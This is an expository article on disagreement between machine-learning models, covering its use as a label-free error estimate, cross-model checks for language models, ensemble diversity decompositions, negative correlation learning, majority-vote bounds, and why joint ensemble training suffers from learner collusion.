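# Disagreement between models as a training objective

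## What disagreement between models is, and how it measures error

Disagreement between machine-learning models is the extent to which models trained for the same task give different answers to the same inputs. It is most often used to detect errors without knowing the right answers, because when two models differ, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement can also be built into training by rewarding it, penalising it or requiring it on particular inputs. Measured disagreement is then no longer just an observation about the models, because training has directly influenced it.

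A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes an input such as an image and returns an answer, usually by computing a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones on a set of labelled examples. Neural network training normally starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task whose outputs are combined by a vote or an average. Each model in the ensemble is called a member.

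The simplest measure of disagreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give different answers. Suppose two models classify ten new images of handwritten digits as 3s or 8s.

| Image | First model | Second model | Answers differ? | True digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | no | 3 |
| b | 8 | 8 | no | 8 |
| c | 8 | 3 | yes | 3 |
| d | 3 | 3 | no | 3 |
| e | 8 | 8 | no | 8 |
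| f | 8 | 8 | no | 8 |
| g | 3 | 8 | yes | 3 |
| h | 3 | 3 | no | 3 |
| i | 3 | 3 | no | 8 |
| j | 8 | 8 | no | 8 |

Filling in the fourth column doesn't require the fifth. The models disagree on two images in ten, a rate of 0.2. Compared with the true digits, the first model is wrong on c and i and the second on g and i, so each also has an error rate of 0.2. The disagreement and error rates match here by coincidence. Image i raises both models' error rates but not their disagreement, because both give the same wrong answer. If the two models had made exactly the same errors, disagreement would have been 0, and if they had shared no errors, it would have been 0.4. In general, two models that each err at rate ε can disagree at any rate from 0 to 2ε.

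A count also ignores the probabilities behind the answers. If one model gives "3" a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49, their answers differ although their predictions are nearly identical. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99, the answers match although the predictions are far apart. A graded measure uses the distance between the predicted probabilities, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. The choice of measure matters because training adjusts the parameters in small steps, and a small step usually changes the distance slightly but leaves the count unchanged.

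### Why disagreement often matches the error rate

Given that wide range, the two rates coincide surprisingly often. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate samples of data disagree about as often as either one errs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same when both networks learn from identical data and only the random elements of training differ, even though one would expect such networks to make mostly the same mistakes. They trained a standard image-recognition network on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over 100 models, networks that differed only in their starting parameters erred on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. When the training data differed too, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. The two rates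 also rose and fell together across networks of different width, depth and training settings, which makes disagreement useful for comparing models as well as for estimating the error of one.

Their explanation rests on calibration. Write the two rates as

$$\mathrm{Err}(h)=\Pr[h(X)\neq Y],\qquad \mathrm{Dis}(h,h')=\Pr[h(X)\neq h'(X)],$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are models from two independent runs of the same training procedure, $X$ is a random input and $Y$ its true label. For a given image, let $q$ be the share of all possible runs whose model answers "3". The ensemble of runs is calibrated if, among all images with the same $q$, a fraction $q$ really are 3s. Take those images. Two independent runs give different answers with probability $q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. As for errors, a fraction $q$ of the images are 3s, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability $1-q$; the remaining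 $1-q$ are 8s, and a random run gets each of those wrong with probability $q$. The total is again $2q(1-q)$. At $q=0.8$, for instance, both rates are 0.32. Averaging over all values of $q$ gives equal disagreement and error for the whole test set. In effect, the true label behaves like the answer of one more member.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes, under a weaker condition that averages over the classes. They also show that the gap between the two rates cannot exceed the ensemble's calibration error. The bound is loose. For the networks that differed only in starting parameters, it was about 0.098, while the actual gap was 0.030.

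Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because the equality is guaranteed on new data only if the ensemble is calibrated on those data, and checking that takes labels, which could be used to compute the error directly. (Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a preprint of the note.) Nor is it safe to assume that calibration carries over to new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its own test images and on a related collection with a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. In both collections, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall under the shift. Test error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so the relationship is fairly robust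 even without the guarantee, though the theory does not explain why.

Label noise also limits how well disagreement measures error. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) considers a task with randomly flipped labels, where even the best possible classifier errs 15% of the time. A random forest (a vote of many decision trees) fits nearly all the noisy training labels, yet its error rate on new inputs is only half a percentage point above that minimum. Its predictions on new inputs hardly depend on which sample it was trained on, so two such forests would agree almost everywhere while each was wrong about 15.5% of the time. Nikolaou concludes that disagreement tracks the error above the unavoidable minimum, and that for learners of this kind the Jiang equality fails by exactly that minimum. The equality does hold for a method that copies the label of the most similar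 training example, because it also copies the noise, which then shows up as disagreement.

### Disagreement between language models

With language models a count of differing answers is awkward, because two correct answers can use different words. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a graded measure instead. One model writes an answer. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer in a single pass and writes nothing. At each token (a word or fragment of a word) the verifier yields a probability for the token that actually stands there, and the authors combine these into what they call cross-model perplexity:

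$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the answer's tokens and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability. The measure equals 1 if the verifier gives every token full probability, and grows as the verifier gives the answer lower probability. In the paper's example, a Llama model confidently dates American entry into the Second World War to 1942, and a Qwen model gives "1942" a low probability. A companion measure, cross-model entropy, averages how spread out the verifier's probabilities are at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose.

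They scored these signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly picked right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, while the first model's own uncertainty, measured by its entropy, averaged 0.595. This is an improvement on the errors that matter most, the ones a model makes with confidence. But cross-model perplexity is still far from reliable, and on trivia questions without a supporting text it did worse than the model's own entropy, at 0.750 against 0.779.

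On MMLU, the verifier need not be the stronger model. Its accuracy advantage over the first model made almost no difference, and the best result of all (0.896) came from two models of the same size from different makers. A stronger verifier did help on trivia questions with a supporting text.

Having the verifier write its own answer and checking whether the two answers match works at least as well as cross-model perplexity. Among pairs whose accuracies differ by more than five points, this comparison reached 0.756 on MMLU against 0.749 for cross-model perplexity, and 0.898 against 0.623 on grade-school arithmetic problems. The argument for cross-model perplexity is therefore mainly that it takes less compute. Gorbett and Jana list other limits. They never tested a verifier weaker than the model it checks, and a correct answer in unexpected wording can raise the score. The measure can also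 fail when both models have the same gaps. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, it fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance. Their models were also small for 2026, with at most 8 billion parameters.

It is doubtful that larger models would do better, since better models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even after the paper controlled for shared developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on the Colombian legal system and found that those failing a question picked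 the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 on that test, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

Flawed questions may explain some of this. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked at 15 graduate-level science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance, but some of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. The check is small, and Ding calls it exploratory. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on graduate-level science questions gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

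### Coloured digits

Models can share errors even on easy questions if there is a gap in the training data. In the earlier example of 3s and 8s, if every 3 in the training images is red and every 8 is green, a model can score perfectly by using shape, colour, or a mixture of the two. This is underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well, so the labels give no reason to prefer one.

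Simplicity bias then determines which rule a network learns. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly makes small parameter changes to lower the loss, tend to rely on the easiest feature that fits. Colour is much easier than shape here because almost any patch of ink shows it, whereas recognising the shape requires telling whether the loops close on the left.

Now suppose the new images come in random colours. This distribution shift exposes colour as a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not after the shift. Two networks trained from different random starts will probably both have learned to rely on colour, so both answer "8" when shown a green 3. They agree on nearly every new image, but each is wrong on about half of them, so an estimate based on disagreement would put the error near zero. Calibration fails because about half the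 new images are like image i in the table. Almost no runs answer "3" on the green 3s, for example, though all of those images are 3s.

Disagreement tracks error better under many real shifts than it does on the coloured digits. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. When the networks had already been trained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three cases (photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs). *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites later work from 2022 in which, across many shifts, agreement on shifted data rose in proportion to agreement on familiar data. But someone with only unlabelled images cannot easily tell whether a shift is one where disagreement matches error or one like the coloured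 digits.

A network that had learned shape would disagree with the colour network on every green 3 and every red 8, but on none of the training images. Their disagreement on unlabelled images of these digits would show that they had learned different rules, but not which rule was intended. Training one network of each kind is hard because simplicity bias pushes every run towards colour.

### From measuring disagreement to optimising it

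When disagreement works as an error estimate, it does so because of how the models were trained. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, each network learned from its own loss without reference to the others, and the calibration argument is about the spread of answers across such runs. Adding disagreement to the objective changes the training runs, so the spread of their answers may no longer match the spread of the true labels.

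The ten-digit example shows how easily disagreement can stop tracking error once models are trained on it. If training penalises disagreement, the second model can satisfy the penalty by copying the first. Disagreement then drops from 0.2 to 0, but both models are still wrong on two images. If training rewards disagreement, the second model can switch its answers on images a and b, which it had right. Disagreement and the second model's error both double to 0.4, while the first model's error stays the same.

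A training objective can use disagreement in three ways. It can raise disagreement, most often through a loss term that rewards diversity among the members of an ensemble. It can lower disagreement, so that separately trained models give the same answers. Or it can raise disagreement only on chosen inputs, while training the models to match the labels on all others. This third approach can also test a finished model, by training another model to disagree with it. For the coloured digits, it would require two networks to be right on every red 3 and green 8 and to differ on the green 3s and red 8s. A colour network and a shape network would satisfy this objective, but so would a pair in which one network answers "3" to all the green 3s and red 8s and the other answers "8".

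## How the loss of an ensemble differs from the average loss of its members

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose two members estimate a number whose true value is 10, and one predicts 8 while the other predicts 13. Under squared error, the usual loss for numerical predictions, the first has a loss of 4 and the second a loss of 9, so the average loss is 6.5. The mean of the two predictions is 10.5, which has a loss of 0.25. Diversity, the average loss minus the ensemble loss, is 6.25. This is also the mean squared distance of the predictions from their mean, since each lies 2.5 from 10.5.

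Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the two quantities always match when an ensemble averages its members and the loss is squared error. Let $f_1,\dots,f_M$ be the members' predictions for one input, $\bar f$ their mean and $y$ the target. A member's distance from the target is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the target, so

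$$(f_i-y)^2=(f_i-\bar f)^2+2(f_i-\bar f)(\bar f-y)+(\bar f-y)^2.$$

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and the last term is the same for every member. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble loss}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (f_i-y)^2}_{\text{average loss}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

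Under squared error, the loss of an ensemble that averages its members' predictions equals the average loss of the members minus the variance of their predictions. Variance can't be negative, so the ensemble loss is never higher than the average loss. It can still be higher than the loss of the best member. For example, if two members predict 10 and 13 and the correct value is 10, the ensemble predicts 11.5 and has a loss of 2.25, while the first member has a loss of 0.

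The diversity term does not depend on the target $y$, so it can be measured on unlabelled inputs. If the true value were 20, the average loss would be 96.5 and the ensemble loss 90.25, but diversity would still be 6.25. Diversity is also never larger than the average loss, so a wide spread guarantees that the members are doing badly on average, though they can also do badly when the spread is narrow. Krogh and Vedelsby used diversity to decide which inputs to label. They trained five networks to approximate a square wave and, at each step, labelled the input with the widest spread of predictions among 800 random candidates. The ensemble had a clearly lower error than one that learned from randomly chosen inputs.

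They also drew a general lesson, "We want the networks to disagree!", provided that the members' own errors do not rise. This condition is hard to meet. If the member at 8 moves to 4, diversity more than triples to 20.25, but the average loss rises to 22.5 and the ensemble loss rises from 0.25 to 2.25. In *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) showed that, in general, the average loss and the diversity share a component. This component measures how much each member's predictions vary with its training data and how far the members' typical predictions lie from one another. It cancels when diversity is subtracted from the average loss, but because both quantities contain it, changing diversity usually changes the average loss as well.

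Wood, Mu and colleagues measured the trade-off between diversity and the average quality of an ensemble's members in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023). When they added more decision trees of a fixed depth, the average quality of the trees stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from diversity. When they compared small and large networks on handwritten digits, the small networks were more diverse, but the large ones made the better ensemble because each was a better model. Diversity is a good guide to an ensemble's gain over its average member only when nothing else changes. The squared correlation between diversity and this gain was above 0.99 as the number of trees grew, but about 0.59 when they kept ten trees and varied their depth. They conclude that maximising diversity is the wrong aim.

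### Cross-entropy and other smooth losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A network computes a score for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. An ensemble can average either the scores or the probabilities, and the meaning of diversity depends on which it averages.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, set out both cases. Let $p_j$ be the probabilities of member $j$. If the ensemble averages scores and converts the result into probabilities $\bar q$, then

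$$\text{diversity}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_j),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_j)=\sum_k \bar q(k)\log\frac{\bar q(k)}{p_j(k)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. As with squared error, diversity is the members' average distance from the ensemble and does not depend on the label. Hansen and Anders Krogh had already built an ensemble method on a decomposition of this kind in Hansen's *Combining Predictors* (2000).

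If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, giving $\bar p$, the label stays in:

$$\text{diversity}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \log\frac{\bar p(k^*)}{p_j(k^*)},$$

where $k^*$ is the right answer. Take two members that have to tell 3s from 8s, and suppose they give "3" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 for "3", while averaging the scores gives 0.71.

| | True digit is 3 | True digit is 8 |
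|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.511 | 1.407 |
| Ensemble loss, averaged probabilities | 0.431 | 1.050 |
| Diversity, averaged probabilities | 0.080 | 0.357 |
| Ensemble loss, averaged scores | 0.342 | 1.238 |
| Diversity, averaged scores | 0.168 | 0.168 |

With averaged scores, diversity is 0.168 whatever the digit is. With averaged probabilities, the same pair of predictions has more than four times as much diversity if the digit is an 8. The ensemble loss is below the average loss in every case, and Wood and colleagues prove this for averaged probabilities in general. They call the label-dependent gap "dependency" rather than diversity. The distinction matters because a penalty or reward on unlabelled inputs can use only a quantity that can be computed without the label.

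The derivation extends to any loss with a second derivative. For a single numerical output, expand the loss of member $j$ around the ensemble's prediction:

$$L(f_j,y)=L(\bar f,y)+L'(\bar f,y)(f_j-\bar f)+\tfrac12 L''(f_j^*,y)(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

Here $f_j^*$ is some point between $\bar f$ and $f_j$, and choosing it correctly makes the equation exact. Averaging over the members again removes the middle term, so

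$$\text{diversity}=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{j=1}^M L''(f_j^*,y)\,(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

This difference is the members' spread weighted by the curvature of the loss, $L''$. For squared error, $L''$ is always 2, which gives Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. For outputs with several components, Jeffares and colleagues replace $L''$ with the matrix of second derivatives.

The general formula is more useful for interpreting diversity than for calculating it. The points $f_j^*$ are unknown and the curvature can depend on the label, so it is easier to subtract the ensemble's loss from the members' average loss. The result can be read as a spread only where the loss curves upwards, as squared error and cross-entropy do. If the loss curves downwards between the members' predictions, diversity can be negative, which means the ensemble's loss is higher than the members' average loss.

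### Why majority votes are different

A majority vote has no smooth loss to expand. Each answer counts as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the ensemble's answer is the one that most members give. Disagreement then helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Suppose three models classify ten images, with each model wrong on exactly four of them. The errors can fall in different places:

| Where the errors fall | Average error | Disagreement between any two models | Error of the vote |
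|---|---|---|---|
| All three models are wrong on the same 4 images | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| One model is wrong on each of 6 images, and all three are wrong on 2 others | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two models are wrong on each of 6 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last two rows have the same average error and the same disagreement, but the vote is wrong three times as often in the last row. Disagreement does harm in that row, because three identical models would have been wrong on only four images.

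Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva gave a formula for this in 2010. For a question with two possible answers,

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average loss}-s\cdot(\text{share of members outvoted}),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the vote is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. If two of three models are right, the average loss is 1/3, and subtracting the outvoted third leaves 0. If two of three are wrong, the average loss is 2/3, and adding the outvoted third makes 1. Brown and Kuncheva called the two cases good and bad diversity. In the bad case the dissenting model has the right answer, but the vote wastes it.

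The sign $s$ depends on the label. Wood and colleagues prove that, under a loss that only counts errors, the gap between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the labels however the answers are combined. So no measure of disagreement alone can determine this gap for votes, whereas the spread determines it for squared error. If members err independently and each is right more than half the time, the vote makes fewer errors than its average member, but models trained on the same data rarely err independently.

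### Putting a weight on diversity

Independent training minimises the average loss, whereas joint training minimises the ensemble loss. Since the two differ by exactly the diversity, a single number β can move between them:

$$L^\beta=\text{average loss}-\beta\cdot\text{diversity}=(1-\beta)\cdot\text{average loss}+\beta\cdot\text{ensemble loss}.$$

Setting β = 0 trains the members independently, and setting β = 1 trains them jointly. Values in between reward diversity, but less than the ensemble loss does.

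The effect on each member is clearest from the gradient, the direction in which training pushes its output. For squared error,

$$\frac{\partial L^\beta}{\partial f_i}=\frac2M\big[(f_i-y)-\beta(f_i-\bar f)\big].$$

The term $(f_i-y)$ pulls the member towards the target, and the term with β pushes it away from the ensemble's mean. With the predictions 8 and 13 and a target of 10, the gradient for the member at 8 is $-2+2.5\beta$. Under independent training (β = 0), the gradient is negative, so gradient descent moves this member up towards the target. At β = 0.8 the gradient is zero and the member does not move. At β = 1 it moves down, away from the target, because the ensemble's mean of 10.5 is too high and lowering either member brings the mean closer to the target.

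If the models are flexible enough to fit all the training labels, the best solution is the same for every 0 ≤ β < 1, and in it all members agree on those labels. This is because both losses in the objective are at least zero, and for β < 1 the objective reaches zero only when every member predicts the target exactly. The weight can still affect how training reaches that solution, and it changes the solution itself when the models are too simple to fit all the labels.

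Raising β above 1 breaks the objective. Move the predictions from 8 and 13 to 3 and 18. Their mean is still 10.5, so the ensemble loss is still 0.25, but the average loss goes from 6.5 to 56.5 and diversity from 6.25 to 56.25. At β = 1.1 the objective falls from −0.375 to −5.375, so training counts the change as an improvement even though both members are much worse and the ensemble is no better. There is no end to this. If the predictions are $10.5-s$ and $10.5+s$, diversity is $s^2$ and the average loss is $s^2+0.25$, which makes the objective

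$$L^\beta=0.25+(1-\beta)s^2.$$

For β < 1, a larger spread $s$ makes the objective worse, so training brings the members' predictions closer together. For β > 1, a larger $s$ always improves the objective, which therefore has no minimum. At β = 1, the spread has no effect, and predictions of −990 and 1,011 score as well as 10 and 11. The members' predictions can then drift in opposite directions without making the objective worse, which Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion.

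Jeffares and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of losses that can grow without limit, the objective has no lower limit when β > 1. As in the example, if one member's loss grows while the ensemble loss stays bounded, the negative factor $(1-\beta)$ drives the objective down indefinitely. Cross-entropy has this problem even though probabilities, unlike numerical predictions, are bounded. If one member gives the right answer a probability close to 1 and another gives it a tiny probability ε, their average is about 0.5, so the ensemble loss stays near 0.69. Each time ε becomes a thousand times smaller, the members' average loss rises by about 3.45, and at β = 1.1 the objective drops by about 0.35. The objective therefore improves as the second member becomes more confidently wrong.

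### Negative correlation learning

Researchers used a version of this objective before anyone had worked out the connection. Yong Liu and Xin Yao developed negative correlation learning in the late 1990s as a way to train several networks at once. Each network minimises its own squared error plus a penalty for straying from the ensemble's mean in the same direction as the others:

$$e_i=\tfrac12(f_i-y)^2+\lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)\sum_{j\neq i}(f_j-\bar f).$$

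Because the deviations add up to zero, the other members' deviations sum to $-(f_i-\bar f)$, and the penalty equals $-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)^2$. Penalising correlated deviations therefore rewards distance from the mean. In the example, the member at 13 deviates by +2.5 and the other by −2.5, so the product is −6.25 and their distance from the mean lowers the penalised error of both.

The original derivation contained a slip. To find the gradient, Liu treated the mean $\bar f$ as a constant that doesn't change when a member's output changes. He then simplified the result with the rule that deviations add up to zero, which requires $\bar f$ to be the actual mean of the outputs. Brown and colleagues showed that these two inconsistent steps lead to

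$$(f_i-y)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f),$$

which is the gradient of the β objective, up to a constant factor, with λ = β. The method thus turned out to have a sound basis that its derivation had not given it. For each training example, the algorithm computes the mean of the members' outputs and then updates every network once with this gradient. At λ = 0 the networks train independently, and at λ = 1 they train as one large network.

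Brown and colleagues also looked for an upper limit on λ. For a network whose output is a weighted sum of its last layer's units, they checked whether the error still curves upwards when one weight in that layer changes. It does only if

$$\lambda<\frac{M}{M-1}.$$

For two members the limit is 2, yet the objective already has no minimum at β = 1.1. The limit misses this because their test varies one member at a time. If the member at 8 stays fixed and the other moves away, the mean moves too, and at β = 1.1 the growing ensemble loss eventually stops it. The objective decreases without bound only when both members move in opposite directions. Staying within the limit is therefore necessary for a minimum to exist, but not sufficient. Brown and colleagues recognised that a tighter limit might exist. In their experiments λ = 1 worked as a practical limit in most but not all cases, and they left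 open whether it could be proved.

Their tests used ensembles of very small networks. In one test, 12 networks with six hidden units each predicted a chemical property of 6,912 compounds. Negative correlation learning reached a mean squared error of 0.587 on the test data, compared with 0.769 for independent training and 0.601 for a Gaussian process, a strong statistical method of the time. The penalty chosen using the validation data was equivalent to λ of about 0.92, so the best objective was close to joint training but not identical to it. On an artificial noisy task, the method also beat bagging (which trains each member on a different resampling of the data) and boosting (which trains members one after another to correct earlier errors), but both beat it on Boston house prices.

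The gain was largest for large ensembles of simple networks, and it shrank as the individual networks grew. With five networks of 50 hidden units on the Boston data, the error was 0.0313 with the penalty and 0.0319 without it, a difference within the margin of error. This is expected if flexible networks can already fit the labels. In a related explanation, Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, connect the diversity penalty with a model's degrees of freedom, roughly its capacity to fit data, and describe diversity as a form of inverse regularisation. Ordinary regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Rewarding diversity lets the model fit the data more closely, which helps networks that are too simple for the task but is of little use to networks with capacity to spare.

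### A bound for majority votes

The β objective needs a smooth loss, so it doesn't carry over directly to votes. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) instead gives an upper bound on how often a vote can be wrong, using the members' average error $R$ and their disagreement $d$. $R$ is averaged over random draws of one member, and $d$ over random draws of two, which may be the same member twice. Each member's chance of being drawn is its weight in the vote.

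A simpler bound uses $R$ alone. Whenever the vote is wrong, members with at least half the weight are wrong, so the vote's error is at most $2R$. This bound can be loose when the members are weak. If every member errs 40% of the time, the bound is 0.8, even if their errors cancel so that the vote is never wrong.

The C-bound adds disagreement. For a question with two possible answers, define the margin on an input as the weight of the members that are right minus the weight of those that are wrong. The vote fails when the margin is zero or below. The mean of the margin is $1-2R$. The mean of its square is $1-2d$, and this doesn't involve the labels, since squaring removes the sign that shows which side was right. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often a quantity with a positive mean can fall to zero or below, given its mean and variance. Applied to the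 margin, it gives

$$\text{error of the vote}\;\le\;1-\frac{(1-2R)^2}{1-2d},\qquad R<\tfrac12.$$

If the members' average error is $R=0.3$, the C-bound on the ensemble's error is $1-0.16/0.4=0.6$ when disagreement is $d=0.3$, and $1-0.16/0.2=0.2$ when $d=0.4$. The increase in disagreement reduces the bound by two thirds without changing the members' average error. Disagreement can't exceed $2R(1-R)$, which is 0.42 here, because the variance of the margin can't be negative. At that limit the bound reaches zero. The C-bound improves on the simpler bound of $2R$ only when $d$ is greater than $R$. At $d=0.2$ it would be 0.73, which is worse than the simpler bound of 0.6.

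The C-bound is only an upper limit on the vote's error, so it is consistent with the result that disagreement can harm a vote. In the three-model example, the rows with vote errors of 0.2 and 0.6 both have $R=0.4$ and $d=0.27$ ($d$ includes pairs that draw the same model twice), so both have a C-bound of 0.91. Three identical models with the same $R$ have a C-bound of 0.96 and a vote error of 0.4. Replacing them with the models in the worst row therefore lowers the bound but raises the error to 0.6.

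The C-bound still works well as an indicator in practice. Germain and colleagues ran AdaBoost on several standard datasets and computed these quantities on held-out data as the ensembles grew. The vote's error had no clear relationship with average error or disagreement alone, but it rose almost linearly with the C-bound. The bound can also become very small for weak members if there are enough of them and their errors are independent. For 100 independent members that are each wrong 40% of the time, it is at most 0.25.

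Germain and colleagues describe MinCq, a learning algorithm that takes a fixed set of voters and chooses their weights to minimise the C-bound on the training data. *Domain adaptation of weighted majority votes via perturbed variation-based self-labeling* (2014) explains that MinCq holds the weighted average error fixed and minimises the denominator, $1-2d$, which means raising disagreement as far as the fixed error allows. This turns the minimisation of a ratio into a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. In the numerical example, MinCq would keep $R$ at 0.3 and look for weights that take $d$ from 0.3 towards 0.4. Germain and colleagues report that MinCq is competitive with AdaBoost and with support vector machines, another standard type of classifier.

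Unlike negative correlation learning, MinCq changes only the voters' weights, not their answers. It can't create disagreement by pushing a voter's predictions away from the target, so it has no counterpart to the runaway at β > 1. But it can give more weight to a less accurate voter that disagrees usefully with the others.

Minimising the bound on training data doesn't guarantee a low value on new data, because $R$ and $d$ are only estimated from the training data. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) derives algorithms that directly minimise guarantees for new data. The easiest of these guarantees to interpret bounds the average error and the disagreement separately. When there are few training examples and the average error is near one half, it can be close to 1, and so almost useless, even if the C-bound on the training data is low.

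## What happens when a diversity term is optimised on the training labels

Joint training looks like the obvious way to train an ensemble, because it minimises the loss of the combined prediction, which is what matters in use. In practice it often does worse than training each member alone. Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of eight network designs both ways on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They averaged the members' probabilities in both cases and measured how often the combined prediction was right. Independent training won with all eight designs, including these five:

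| Members | Independent training | Joint training | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.11% | 68.91% | 4.20 |
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.10% | 62.74% | 5.36 |
| 3 DenseNet | 70.62% | 60.81% | 9.81 |
| 5 MobileNet V3-small | 67.43% | 57.34% | 10.09 |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.25% | 42.69% | 13.56 |

Joint training also did worse on the smaller CIFAR datasets, whether the ensemble averaged probabilities or scores. A 2020 paper reported excellent results from two forms of joint training, but later work showed that its ensemble members had been trained independently by mistake.

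### Learner collusion

Independent training (β = 0) and joint training (β = 1) differ only in the weight on diversity, so Jeffares and colleagues looked to the diversity term to explain the difference in results. They attribute it to learner collusion, in which ensemble members drift in opposite directions without changing the combined prediction.

Suppose three copies of one network add offsets of +4, −1 and −3 to their outputs. Their diversity under squared error is 8.67, but their average prediction is the same as the original network's. Independent training would bring the offsets closer together, because their spread raises the copies' average loss.

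Joint training does not correct members' errors that offset each other. At β = 1 the gradient depends only on $\bar f-y$, the error of the ensemble's mean, so a member that is too high and a member that is too low get the same push, which does not bring them closer together. "Collusion" is a metaphor here, since the members can coordinate only through the gradient they share.

If members collude, three effects should follow. Jeffares and colleagues tested for each on four regression datasets, using ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks and varying β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

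They expected diversity to be out of proportion to the ensemble's error. On held-out data, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. The objective can be rewritten to show why the rise comes so late. Up to a constant factor, it is the members' average squared distance from a shifted target,

$$\tilde y=y-\alpha(\bar f-y),\qquad \beta=1-\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

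In the earlier example with predictions of 8 and 13 and a true value of 10, the mean is too high by 0.5. At β = 0.75, α is 1 and the shifted target is 9.5. At β = 0.99, α is 9 and the target is 5.5. As β approaches 1, α grows without limit, so even a small ensemble error moves the members' targets far from the true value.

They also expected much of the diversity to come from constant offsets. To test this, they computed how far each member's predictions were above or below the ensemble's, averaged over all inputs, and subtracted that offset from the member's predictions. This doesn't change the combined prediction, because the offsets add up to zero. At β = 1, subtracting them typically removed about half of the diversity. The rest may not be genuine either, since offsets that vary from input to input can also cancel, and this test cannot detect them.

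Finally, colluding members should depend on one another. Jeffares and colleagues removed a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time, repeating this 100 times for each ensemble. The error rose steeply for values of β near 1 and changed little for the others. Removing colluding members raises the error because the remaining offsets no longer cancel. In the example above, removing the copy at +4 leaves offsets that average −2, so the combined prediction moves by 2.

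These tests are good evidence that jointly trained members have offsets that cancel, but weaker evidence that the offsets cause the loss of accuracy. On one of the four datasets, about the popularity of Facebook posts, diversity rose sharply while the ensemble's test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature in that dataset carries almost all the useful information, so real diversity would not have helped. The tests also used small regression networks, whereas the large drops in accuracy were in image classification.

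In classification experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the generalisation gap (the ensemble's loss on test images minus its loss on training images) levelled off under independent training but grew much larger under joint training. Jointly trained ensembles also raised diversity early in training and reduced the members' own losses only later. However, their training loss fell more slowly, so overfitting may not be the only problem.

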